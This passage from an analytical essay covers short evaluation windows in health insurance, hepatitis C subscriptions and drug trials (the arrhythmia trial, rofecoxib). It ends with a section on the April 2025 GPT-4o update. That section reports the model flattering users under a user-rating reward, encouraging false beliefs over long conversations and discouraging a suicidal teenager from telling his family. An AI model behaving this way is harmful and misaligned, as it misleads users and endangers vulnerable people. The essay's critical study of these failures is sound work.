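The measure also had a short evaluation window. It counted a patient who filled one prescription and then stopped as a success, although the drug helps only those who keep taking it. Test data showed substantial underuse 180 days after a heart attack, so NCQA introduced a second measure of whether patients are still taking the drug after six months. NCQA began reporting it in earnest in 2008.

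Insurers did respond to the new measure. Independence Blue Cross, for example, used it in setting doctors' incentive payments for 2014. Plans' compliance was 84% for that year's reporting period, according to the American College of Physicians' *Persistence of Beta-Blocker Treatment after a Heart Attack* (2017), which described the measure as already close to its ceiling. The two rates cover somewhat different patients, so the 14-point gap is only a rough guide to how many people stop treatment. Still, plans seem to have nearly perfected the step that counted toward their score while a later step lagged. Patients stop taking drugs for many reasons, including side effects, and nothing here suggests that plans cheated. The first measure gave them no credit for what happened after the first week.

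Scores may also help get payers to fund other kinds of prevention. Medicare's public ratings may be one reason its private plans come closer to government targets than marketplace plans do.

### Paying for a cure by subscription

Hepatitis C shows most clearly how the timing of costs can block a worthwhile treatment. The virus spreads through blood and damages the liver over decades, often without symptoms until late. Drugs introduced in 2013 cure more than 95% of patients in a few months, but their list prices were initially as high as $84,000. *Subscriptions to Prescriptions* (Flynn, Lemont and Willage, 2025) cites an estimate that each cure saves Medicaid $15,907 a year.

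Under the payoff formula, if the saving continued every year, a payer that kept all its patients would recover $84,000 in the sixth year. A payer with 80% retention never would, because its expected savings add up to only about $64,000 however long it waits. At $24,000, the list price of a generic version released in 2019, the same payer would break even in the third year. But at 53% retention, the average for a marketplace insurer, expected savings come to only about $18,000, so even the cheaper drug would lose money. The exact break-even points will differ because payers negotiate discounts and savings vary widely between patients, but a lower price clearly makes up for a good deal of churn.

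A state government should have more reason than most insurers to pay for hepatitis C treatment. Louisiana pays for the care of its prisoners and, with federal help, its Medicaid members, so it can still benefit from treating a prisoner who later moves to Medicaid. Yet in 2018 fewer than 3% of infected people in these two groups received the drugs, at a cost of over $30 million. The state required evidence of liver damage and a period of sobriety before it would pay.

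The main obstacle was the annual budget. At least 39,000 people in the state's care had the virus, and New Hampshire Public Radio (2019) reports an official estimate that treating them would cost $760 million, more than the state spent on schools, veterans and prisons combined. Covering patients for many years is therefore not enough if the payer cannot afford the first year of treatment.

In July 2019 Louisiana made a five-year agreement for hepatitis C treatment with Asegua Therapeutics, a subsidiary of the drug company Gilead. The state pays for each treatment until it reaches an annual cap, set at about its 2018 spending. After that, rebates cut the price of further treatments to nearly zero. HHS's *Eliminating Hepatitis C in Louisiana* (2020) calls this a "modified subscription payment model." Asegua gets almost all of a budget it would otherwise have shared with rivals, and the state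 has a strong incentive to find more patients.

Louisiana could threaten to buy elsewhere because, by 2019, several companies sold drugs that worked about equally well. Flynn and colleagues cite theoretical work in which a monopolist sets the subscription fee high enough to capture the whole benefit. A state might therefore get a much worse deal on a new cure that only one company sells.

*Medicaid Subscription-Based Payment Models and Implications for Access to Hepatitis C Medications* (Auty, Shafer and Griffith, 2021) measured the effect of Louisiana's subscription model on prescriptions in the first year. It compared Louisiana with a weighted average of other states whose earlier prescribing had followed a similar path (a method called synthetic control). Louisiana's prescriptions rose from 43 to 206 per 100,000 Medicaid members per quarter. Relative to the comparison, the increase was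 about 535%, with a 95% range from 229% to 1,125%.

Washington State started a similar scheme on the same day, with a different supplier, and saw no significant change. It had already dropped its liver damage and sobriety requirements in 2016, whereas Louisiana dropped them when the subscription began. To separate the effect of the subscription from that of dropping the requirements, Auty and colleagues compared Louisiana with nine other states that had dropped similar ones. In that comparison, the increase was 180%, so dropping the requirements seems to explain much of the rise but not all of it. The subscription may also have made dropping them affordable, which would make it partly responsible for that share of the rise too. Washington's result suggests that free additional treatments do little by themselves, though the pandemic disrupted care during that first year.

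Sources disagree on how many people were treated. Flynn and colleagues put the number at 30,259 by the end of 2022, or about two-thirds of everyone infected in the state. The Louisiana Department of Health's *Over 11,000 Louisiana residents have accessed hepatitis C life-saving medication* (2022) gives about 11,200 as of June that year, of whom 9,687 were on Medicaid. The larger figure comes from prescription data, and because a 12-week course usually takes three monthly prescriptions, it probably counts many patients three times. Dividing 30,259 by three gives about 10,100, close to the state's Medicaid count. If so, Louisiana had treated about a quarter of infected people by mid-2022 and was far behind the goal it announced at the 2019 launch, which was to treat 31,000 by the end of 2024. The O'Neill Institute (2024) notes that the state's plan included no commitment to publish annual progress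 reports, which would have helped settle such questions.

Flynn and colleagues also found 11% to 13% fewer deaths from related conditions over the first four years, or 300 to 400 deaths avoided, and 27% fewer liver transplants. Deaths from heart disease, diabetes and unrelated cancers did not fall in the same way, so a general improvement in the state's health probably doesn't explain the results. But if only about 10,000 people received treatment, the programme prevented one death for roughly every 30 patients within a few years, which would be remarkable for a disease that usually takes decades to kill. Flynn and colleagues suggest that the state may have treated the sickest patients first. Their count of related deaths also includes cirrhosis, liver cancer and some kidney disease from any cause, so something other than the programme may account for some of the fall. The true effect on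 deaths so far may well be smaller, though later benefits could be larger.

The financial case is stronger. Because the cap held drug spending steady, the main new cost was finding patients. Flynn and colleagues assumed the state would test people at random for $60 each, and estimated a total cost of about $83 million, or roughly $4,150 for each of the 20,200 additional prescriptions. If each patient accounts for three prescriptions, the cost is about $12,300 per additional patient, still less than one year's estimated saving.

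Some patients who start treatment also do not finish it. In the first two years, according to the Louisiana Department of Health, 83% of Medicaid patients with an opioid use disorder completed treatment, compared with 90% of other patients. Only 51% of the first group and 63% of the second had a test confirming a cure. Many of the rest never had the test, so some of them were probably cured too.

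Senator Bill Cassidy introduced a bill for a national version in June 2025, but congress.wiki (2025) lists no progress since. Prices have fallen so far that the Congressional Budget Office expects wider treatment to save more on other care than it costs. But Fendrick told Incollingo that many eligible patients still face hurdles, such as waiting for their insurer's approval.

### Letting insurers keep the savings

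Mandates and subscriptions barely change the insurer's share of later savings. Changing risk adjustment could increase that share. Risk adjustment is usually annual, so when an insurer makes a member healthier, it soon receives less money for that member.

Evidence from Medicare Advantage suggests that insurers respond to payment incentives. Reif and colleagues cite a study in which vaccination rates fell when officials added diagnoses to the payment formula, including some for diseases that vaccines prevent. Insurers now received more money for members with those diseases, so they had less reason to prevent them. They also cite an analysis of German public insurance in which successful prevention left the insurer worse off, because the payments it received fell by more than it saved.

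One proposal is to calculate each member's payments ten years ahead and leave them unchanged if the member's health improves. In the example given, a 40-year-old man has an expected cost of care of €1,720 in the first year, which rises with age and medical inflation. A treatment doubles the first year's cost but eventually cuts later costs by 30%. The table shows the insurer's ten-year totals.

| | Cost of care | Payments received | Result for the insurer |
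|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | €23,211 | €23,211 | €0 |
| Treatment, payments updated every year | €19,132 | €17,896 | −€1,236 |
| Treatment, payments set for ten years | €19,132 | €23,211 | +€4,079 |

The treatment saves about €4,100 in total. The insurer keeps the whole saving under ten-year payments, but if payments are updated annually, it pays for the treatment and then loses more in payments than it saves on care.

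Members could still switch insurers every year. The new insurer would receive payments based on a new ten-year assessment, and the old one would receive or pay the difference for the years left in its original period. Suppose a member leaves after three years, and the new assessment puts expected costs €500 a year lower than the original one did. The old insurer would receive €3,500 for the remaining seven years. If expected costs had risen by the same amount, it would pay €3,500. The old insurer would therefore keep a financial stake in the member's later health, which insurers otherwise lose when members switch.

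No country has tried this, and it could have several problems. Costs are harder to predict over ten years than over one. Large errors would matter little if they were random, but an insurer that could spot members whose payments were too low would have a reason to avoid them. Low costs also may not reflect good health near the end of life, when keeping someone alive can be expensive. Reif and colleagues would shorten the period to five years for people over 70 and to one year for those over 80. This would limit the problem but bring back the short window for many of the people most likely to fall ill. Insurers would also still have little financial reason to fund care that helps members without saving money.

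For AI, a mandate would need an independent body to decide which precautions are worth requiring. A published score would need an early measure that reliably predicts later harm. A subscription would need competing suppliers and a buyer who expects to bear the later costs. Payments for later outcomes would need someone to follow users after they leave.

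## Drug trials: which drugs get developed and which harms are found late

Before drug companies can sell a product, they have to measure its effects on patients, sometimes for more than ten years. This long evaluation window protects patients, but it also gives companies a reason to develop drugs that show results quickly. The FDA can shorten the wait by accepting surrogate endpoints, but this risks approving drugs that do harm. Other dangers are found only years after approval, often because the early trials were too small to reveal them.

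### How slow trials use up a patent

A US patent lasts 20 years from the filing date. Drug companies usually file when they discover a compound, before testing it on patients, so each year of trials leaves them one less year to sell the drug without competition from cheap copies. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, give this as one of two reasons why companies may neglect slow projects. The other is that companies may discount distant profits more steeply than society does.

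Two prostate cancer trials published in 2011 show how much the length of a trial can vary. One, funded by a company, tested a drug in men whose cancer had spread. It followed them for a median of 13 months and took three years in all. The other, funded by the US National Cancer Institute, tested a treatment for cancer that had not spread. It followed patients for a median of nine years and took 18 years in all.

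If a company is no more impatient than society, the share of a drug's useful life that falls under patent is

1 − δ^(20 − t),

where t is the number of years between the patent and the first sale. The discount factor δ also allows for the chance that a better drug comes along. With δ at 0.9, a drug that takes three years to reach the market has 83% of its discounted life under patent, while one that takes 18 years has 19%. If the company marks down each future year by a further 5%, the shares fall to 55% and 7%. Impatience hurts both projects, but it hurts the slow one more.

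After a drug's patent expires, patients still benefit from it and pay less, but its developer earns little. This misplaced payoff is much like the insurer's, except that a drug company knows in advance when it will lose the later profits.

### Fewer trials for patients who live longer

Budish and colleagues looked for gaps in what companies and governments tested, because nobody keeps a list of the drugs that companies chose not to develop. For most cancers, the FDA wants evidence that a drug helps patients live longer. The longer patients usually survive, the longer it takes to show an improvement. Budish and colleagues therefore matched a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with records of how long patients lived.

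| Patients in the trial | Five-year survival | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer that has returned | Very low | 17,679 |
| Cancer that has spread to distant organs | About 10% | 11,923 |
| Cancer that has spread nearby | About 50% | 10,404 |
| Cancer that has not spread | About 70% | 6,083 |
| People without cancer (prevention) | – | 523 |

Across 201 groups of patients, defined by cancer type and stage, groups with a survival rate ten percentage points higher had about 9% fewer trials. Adjusting for the number of patients, or for the years of life lost, made little difference.

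The pattern does not prove that companies neglect slow research. There may be fewer promising ideas for drugs to treat early cancers, and a government that cared only about patients would also prefer a drug that arrives in three years to an equally good one that arrives in 18 years.

Comparing publicly and privately funded trials helps with the second objection. For each ten-point rise in survival, the number of publicly funded trials fell by about 9% and the number of privately funded ones by about 13%. So public funders also favour quicker projects, but less strongly. Nearly all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known funder were publicly funded. However, the registry lists no funder for about half of all trials. Public funders may also choose slow projects because companies avoid them. In that case, the difference would still be evidence that companies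 neglect slow projects, but it would be a poor measure of how much.

### What blood cancers add

Blood cancers help answer the other objection, that early cancers may offer fewer ideas for drugs. Doctors can soon tell whether a leukaemia drug is working by counting blood cells and examining bone marrow. The FDA has long accepted these measurements as surrogate endpoints. In a sample of approvals between 1990 and 2002, 92% of those for blood cancers relied on a surrogate, compared with 53% for other cancers.

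Among blood cancers, trials were no less common for patients who lived longer. This is evidence that a shortage of ideas doesn't explain the lack of trials for longer-lived patients with other cancers, since a shortage should have affected blood cancers too. Overall, blood cancers had about twice as many trials as other cancers with the same survival rate.

Among cancers with very low survival, where a surrogate saves little time, Budish and colleagues found similar numbers of trials for blood cancers and other cancers. If blood cancers attracted more research just because they were easier to study, they should have had more trials in this group too. This makes the surrogate a more convincing explanation, though something peculiar to slower blood cancers could still account for part of the difference.

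The additional trials seem to have helped patients. Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved more for blood cancers than for others, and the difference was largest where patients already lived longest. Budish and colleagues used this difference to estimate that if other cancers had had equally short trials, their five-year survival would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average. If a rise in five-year survival from 0% to 100% adds 8.1 years of life, the gain is 1.07 years per patient, or about 890,000 life-years among Americans diagnosed in 2003.

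The estimate is very uncertain. At $100,000 per life-year, the loss is $89 billion, with a 95% range from $7 billion to $172 billion. The estimate also includes more than the damage done by patents and impatience, because shorter trials would have helped patients even if companies had made ideal choices. It assumes that other cancers could have had surrogates as good as blood counts.

Cancer prevention fits the same explanation. Budish and colleagues examined all six cancer-preventing drugs and vaccines that the FDA had approved. Publicly funded trials supported two, including tamoxifen for breast cancer, and the other four relied on surrogate endpoints. Cervical cancer vaccines, for example, were approved because they prevented infection with the virus that causes the disease.

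A government could instead start a drug's patent term when the drug goes on sale. US law already restores half a year of patent protection for each year of trials, up to five years. In the model, the best policy goes further and gives drugs that need long trials more protection after launch than drugs that need short ones. But longer protection keeps prices high for longer, and it would not reduce impatience. The cancer data cannot separate the effect of patents from that of impatience, so it is hard to predict how much patent reform would achieve. Subsidies for slow research, or for finding reliable surrogate endpoints, would help in either case.

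Finding good surrogates may require public money. The Framingham Heart Study, which the US government funded for decades, identified high blood pressure and cholesterol as causes of heart disease. Later trials of drugs such as statins could use them as early measurements. A single company would have had little reason to pay for the study, since its rivals could also use the results.

### When a surrogate misleads

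After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. The extra beats can turn into a fatal rhythm, so suppressing them seemed certain to save lives. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses Holman's argument that the drug industry's financial interests contributed heavily to this confidence.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which had US government support, tested the idea. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the researchers first gave patients one of three drugs and used a portable monitor to check whether it suppressed the extra beats. It did in 1,727 of the 2,309 patients recruited by March 1989. Only these patients went on to the main trial, which randomly assigned them to receive the drug or a placebo. Treatment had therefore already succeeded in everyone in the main trial,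 as judged by the early measurement.

After an average of ten months, 7.7% of the patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had died, compared with 3.0% of those on placebo. The researchers stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Clinician (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Nonfatal problems such as fainting and heart failure were about equally common in both groups, so doctors watching their own patients would have had little warning.

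A drug's total effect on deaths combines its effect through the surrogate with all its other effects, but the early measurement captures only the effect through the surrogate. The drugs caused a net increase of almost five deaths per 100 patients. If suppressing the extra heartbeats saved any lives, the drugs' other effects must have caused more deaths than the net increase shows.

A trustworthy surrogate therefore has to be part of how the disease develops, as well as predict which patients will fare badly. Budish and colleagues give the example of PSA, a protein whose level in the blood rises with the extent of prostate cancer. PSA does not make the cancer progress, so a drug could lower the level without prolonging anyone's life. Infection with the virus that causes cervical cancer is a better surrogate because it is a step toward the disease.

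But a plausible mechanism is not enough, since extra heartbeats also seemed to lead to death. The best evidence for a surrogate comes from earlier trials, preferably of several kinds of drug, in which treatments that improved the surrogate also improved the later outcome. Blood pressure has this support as a surrogate for strokes, and an AI benchmark would need similar evidence before a developer could rely on it to predict later results. Even with such evidence, a drug that works in a new way may have side effects that earlier drugs lacked.

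*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how the researchers kept testing the third drug, moricizine, against placebo rather than assume it would fail like the others. They also changed the entry rules to recruit patients at higher risk. Doctors seem to have been less careful in applying the flecainide results. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that they extended a finding about people who had recently had heart attacks to people with many other heart conditions, without direct evidence.

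### The first warning about rofecoxib

Merck began selling rofecoxib (Vioxx), a painkiller that caused less stomach damage than older drugs, in May 1999. It withdrew the drug in September 2004 because of heart attacks and strokes. By then, more than 80 million people had taken it.

The trials that support a new drug's approval are usually too small to detect this kind of risk. Most enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less (Medical Xpress, 2017). In a six-month trial with 500 patients on rofecoxib and 500 on placebo, about four patients on the drug and two on placebo would have a heart attack, stroke or other serious clot, based on the rates that researchers later measured. That difference would be too small to distinguish from chance. Following more patients would help as much as following them for longer, at least if the risk begins early.

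The first clear warning came from VIGOR, a Merck trial that compared rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* reports that rofecoxib roughly halved serious stomach damage but that more patients taking it had heart attacks. The rates were 0.5% on rofecoxib and 0.1% on naproxen, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, and the FDA received the results in June 2000, 13 months after the launch. *Cardiovascular Risk of Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* reports that the risk of cardiovascular problems of all kinds was 2.37 times as high on rofecoxib, with a 95% range from 1.39 to 4.06.

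VIGOR had no placebo group, so either rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. The VIGOR paper suggested that naproxen protected the heart, as aspirin does. To explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent about four in five heart attacks, which would be a surprisingly large effect for a painkiller. But the rates imply only about 20 heart attacks with rofecoxib and four with naproxen, and patients took 50 mg of rofecoxib a day, twice the maximum recommended for long-term use. Some doubt was reasonable in 2000, but it was a reason to promptly run a large placebo-controlled trial measuring heart attacks, not to assume that the drug was safe.

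The journal that published VIGOR later said that inaccuracies and deletions in the article cast doubt on its data on heart problems. In April 2002 the drug's label gained a warning about heart attacks and strokes, but sales continued.

### When the risk began

Merck withdrew rofecoxib because of APPROVe, a trial of whether it could prevent bowel polyps. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports that 2,586 patients took either 25 mg of rofecoxib or a placebo daily for up to three years. The researchers had planned from the start to monitor heart problems. They ended the trial about two months early, on 30 September 2004. By then, 46 patients on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo had suffered a confirmed heart attack, stroke or other serious clot (1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patients per year). Ten patients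 had died in each group.

Bresalier and colleagues reported that the additional risk from rofecoxib became apparent only after 18 months. If so, no six-month trial could have revealed it, however many patients enrolled. People who had taken the drug for a shorter time would also have had less reason to worry. Merck had an interest in that conclusion because patients were suing it.

In 2006 the journal corrected the article, which had misstated the statistical test behind the claim. NEJM Clinician (2006) reports that the journal's own statistical consultant did not think the data showed that shorter courses were safe. In a letter that HealthDay quotes, the cardiologist Steven Nissen wrote that the two groups began to diverge within four to six months. Patient Care describes separate Oxford research in which the risk rose from the start of treatment. Merck continued to defend the 18-month threshold.

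In the original article, blood pressure already differed between the groups by the fourth week, and rates of heart failure and related problems differed by about the fifth month. The trial's final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), followed most patients for at least a year after treatment ended. It counted 59 serious events in the rofecoxib group and 34 in the placebo group, a risk 1.79 times as high, and this ratio did not change much over time. The trial was too small to show exactly when the risk began, but it now seems more likely to have begun early than after 18 months.

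The way researchers counted events may have helped to hide the harm, because the 2005 analysis included only events during treatment and up to 14 days after a patient's last dose. About 32% of the rofecoxib group stopped treatment early, compared with 25% of the placebo group, and high blood pressure was one of the most common reasons. If the patients who stopped were also the most likely to have heart attacks, the analysis left out later heart attacks among the patients at highest risk. In this way, a three-year trial can have a much shorter evaluation window for many of its patients.

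Merck had used a longer window in three trials of rofecoxib in Alzheimer's disease, which Psaty and Kronmal (2008) describe using documents disclosed in litigation. In those trials, unlike many other Merck trials, the plan was to analyse everyone assigned to each group, and the researchers recorded deaths among most patients even after they had stopped taking the drug.

So the harm was probably measurable long before the withdrawal. It took years to collect enough cases and get people to accept the less convenient explanation.

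### What medical records could have revealed

Doctors and patients can report suspected side effects to regulators, but they report fewer than one in ten serious ones. They are especially likely to miss a side effect that is also a common illness. When a 74-year-old who takes a painkiller for arthritis has a heart attack, nobody has much reason to suspect the drug, and only a comparison across many patients can reveal the connection.

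*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) examined how soon British medical records could have revealed the drug's cardiovascular risk. The study included 3,218 rofecoxib users who had a first heart attack, stroke or diagnosis of heart failure between 1999 and 2004. One method compared each patient's use of the drug in the three months before the event with their use in earlier periods. If the drug were harmless, use should have been similar in both. With two years of data, this method already showed nearly four times the risk while patients were taking the drug. A second method compared these patients with similar users who had had no such event. It needed three years of data to show a clear difference, which was 46%.

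The second result is probably more reliable. As Moslemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge, the first method exaggerates the risk when a drug is becoming more popular, because patients are more likely to be taking it later, whatever its effects. Rofecoxib was new to the market during those two years. Either method would have produced a warning from the records by mid-2002, more than two years before the withdrawal. A Danish study they cite put the earliest possible detection at 1.5 years with one method and 3.5 with another. All these researchers knew which drug and illness to examine, whereas a regulator screening thousands of combinations would also get many false alarms.

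Moslemzadeh and colleagues suggest that rofecoxib may have caused 1.3 million heart attacks and strokes worldwide. They applied APPROVe's excess of 16 events per 1,000 patients to all 80 million users, but APPROVe's patients took the drug for about two and a half years on average. If the typical user took it for three months at the same monthly risk, the total would be about 140,000. Patients bore most of the harm, and most of those affected could never know whether the drug was responsible.

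### How often drugs turn out to have new risks

The scale of the rofecoxib case was unusual, but new risks often emerge after approval. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. By February 2017, 71 of them (32%) had been linked to a safety event. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, far longer than most pre-approval trials last.

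The 123 events were 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US drug label), 59 public safety notices and three withdrawals. In most cases, then, the drug stayed on sale, but doctors and patients learned something that might change how they used it. The figures count only the harms that somebody noticed, so a drug with no safety event may be safe or may have had little scrutiny.

Safety events were about twice as frequent among drugs with accelerated approval, the route for drugs whose surrogates have weaker evidence behind them. They were also nearly twice as frequent among drugs approved close to the FDA's decision deadline. But drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events as other drugs. So a quick decision is not by itself a sign of danger, perhaps because the FDA finishes sooner when the evidence is clear.

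*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) examined 52 cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020. The FDA later took some safety action on 36 of them (69%), after a median of 2.2 years. This share is higher than in Downing and colleagues' study, but most of the actions were ordinary additions to the label's warnings, which that study did not count. Six drugs received new boxed warnings, four were the subject of safety notices and two left the market for safety reasons. By Downing and colleagues' definition, the share is at most 23%, over a generally shorter period.

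### Studies after approval

In 2007, three years after rofecoxib was withdrawn, Congress gave the FDA stronger powers to require safety studies of drugs already on sale. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* lists that law as one of four legal grounds on which the agency can now require further research.

Looking for harm seems to reveal more of it. Mooghali and colleagues compared drugs whose required follow-up studies included a safety analysis with drugs whose studies did not. The FDA later acted on 12 of the 13 drugs in the first group and 24 of the 39 in the second. But the groups are small, and the agency may have asked for safety analyses when it already suspected a problem.

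A required study also needs a suitable design. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea*, published in 2026, reviews 24 studies that companies had to carry out there. None found a drug to be significantly more or less effective than earlier trials had indicated, and several safety results matched what doctors already knew. The drugs may have performed as expected, but none of the studies had a comparison group. In APPROVe, patients taking rofecoxib had 1.5 serious events a year per 100 patients, compared with 0.78 in the placebo group. Without the placebo group, the rofecoxib rate would hardly have looked alarming in patients with an average age of 59. A study like the Korean ones could have followed thousands of rofecoxib users to the end and still missed the added risk.

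### Sentinel and the problem of churn

The 2007 law also required the FDA to build a system that searches existing medical data for harms, instead of waiting for reports. The system, called Sentinel, runs the same analysis on insurance claims and health records held by many organizations, each of which keeps its own data. It can include comparison groups and far more patients than a trial, so it addresses two of the weaknesses that delayed action on rofecoxib. The British and Danish studies make it plausible that such a system would have detected the drug's harm sooner, although those studies used other databases.

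Sentinel can track patients for only a limited time because a US insurer's records of a member usually end when the member leaves, often within five years. Insurance claims are therefore much better suited to finding heart attacks in the first year of treatment than cancers a decade later.

### Confirming the benefit

Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug before showing that it helps patients, but the company still has to show this afterwards. Once the drug is on sale, the company has less to gain from finishing the study, and patients have less reason to join one in which they might not receive the drug. Of the 52 cancer drugs that Mooghali and colleagues examined, 33 had moved to full approval for their original use by April 2025, 11 had lost approval for that use, and eight were still waiting at least four years after accelerated approval.

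So the process does reach decisions for most drugs, including unfavourable ones. But a drug can get full approval without proof that it helps patients live longer or better. Mooghali and colleagues cite earlier research in which many cancer drugs still lacked that proof after the FDA had converted them to full approval. A regulator can meet its deadline by replacing one surrogate with another and still learn little about whether the drug has these benefits.

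In December 2022 Congress tried to reduce the delays. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must report their progress about every six months, and the agency has a faster procedure for withdrawing approval if a company does not carry out its study or the drug fails. Starting the trial before approval is probably the most useful change, because the company still needs the FDA's consent and patients cannot yet get the drug outside the trial.

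The FDA approved all 52 drugs by 2020, before the new rules, so they cannot show whether the rules work. Many confirmatory trials for drugs approved in 2023, the first under the new rules, would still be running even if they were on schedule. The rules also focus more on proving benefit than on finding rare or slow harms, which a confirmatory trial may be too small to detect.

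## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, flatter users after about four days, whereas Merck sold rofecoxib for more than five years before withdrawing it. OpenAI soon published two accounts of what went wrong, and the New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, so outsiders can follow the decision in unusual detail.

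### A new reward signal

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, it tested many small changes to training separately and then combined them into a single model. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of these added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

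OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." It did not give the weights, but an invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering reply one point below a candid one, and user ratings score it two points above. If user ratings get 20% of the weight, the candid reply still leads by 0.4 points. At 40%, the flattering reply leads by 0.2 points, and training makes flattery more common. Two changes that each moved 20% of the weight to user ratings would therefore look harmless when tested separately, but together they would favour flattery.

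User ratings may favour flattery because the person rating the reply is also the person it flatters. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Someone rating a reply about another person's business plan has less reason to enjoy praise for it.

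OpenAI had also trained GPT-4o on users' preferences before April. ChatGPT showed people pairs of replies millions of times a day and recorded which they preferred, as Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*. Some staff warned that relying too heavily on these signals could make the model unsafe, but GPT-4o was popular, and engineers kept using the signals in later updates. So the thumbs ratings probably strengthened a tendency the model already had.

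### The decision to launch

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose the update. Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, kept a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and then A/B tested these on some users. A version that staff called HH performed best. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

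By then, the share of people returning each day or week had become an important measure of success at OpenAI. The company had hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, recalled that this was controversial because colleagues asked why it mattered whether people used the product.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI's account is vaguer. The company acknowledges that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but says that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some were more worried about tone and style. Employees may remember their warnings as clearer than they were, and OpenAI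 has some reason to play them down. In both accounts, people who talked to the model noticed something that the numbers had not shown.

OpenAI had to choose whether to act on the testers' impressions or on the good results from its offline evaluations and A/B tests. It launched the update because users in the A/B tests had liked the model, and later called this decision "the wrong call."

The A/B result was also weaker evidence than it may have seemed. HH combined the new personality with improvements in areas such as science, coding and memory, so users may have come back for better answers and put up with the flattery.

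OpenAI rolled HH out on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025, and users complained almost immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT said it had potential. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation, to limit the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

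### Crises over months of use

Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Not all of these cases can be attributed to the update, because it was available for only a few days.

Some of the trouble began before the April update. In March, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received many emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking with ChatGPT about suicide that month and died in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents have sued OpenAI.

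The rollback did not end the problem, because it restored a March version, known as GG, that was also sycophantic. Altman wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August.

No one knows how many of these crises ChatGPT caused. It had hundreds of millions of users, so some would have had a crisis while using it whatever it told them. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A comparable figure from early 2025 would help show whether the sycophantic versions made these signs more common, but OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. Its investigators were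 looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation.

The individual cases are still troubling, because in several of them ChatGPT encouraged false beliefs over days or weeks. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. That problem needs a different test from the one for a model that overpraises a business idea in a single reply.

### A short window or a missing test

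OpenAI wrote in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. By this explanation, the evaluation window was too short. Its second account, three days after the rollback finished, suggests the simpler explanation that none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy.

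OpenAI had good reason to run such a test. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already ruled out flattering users, as Fortune noted during the rollback. Methods for testing sycophancy were also available. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces them back to work by Perez and colleagues, who generated test questions automatically and found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. Sharma and colleagues later found similar behaviour in five AI assistants. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had its own sycophancy evaluation in 2022. According to VentureBeat, developer Tim Duffy had published a benchmark comparing sycophancy across models by the time of the rollback.

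The lack of a sycophancy test explains the April update better than the short evaluation window does. The flattery was visible in single replies, testers sensed it before launch, and two days of public use were enough to convince OpenAI there was a problem. An automated test could probably have compared HH with GG in less than a day.

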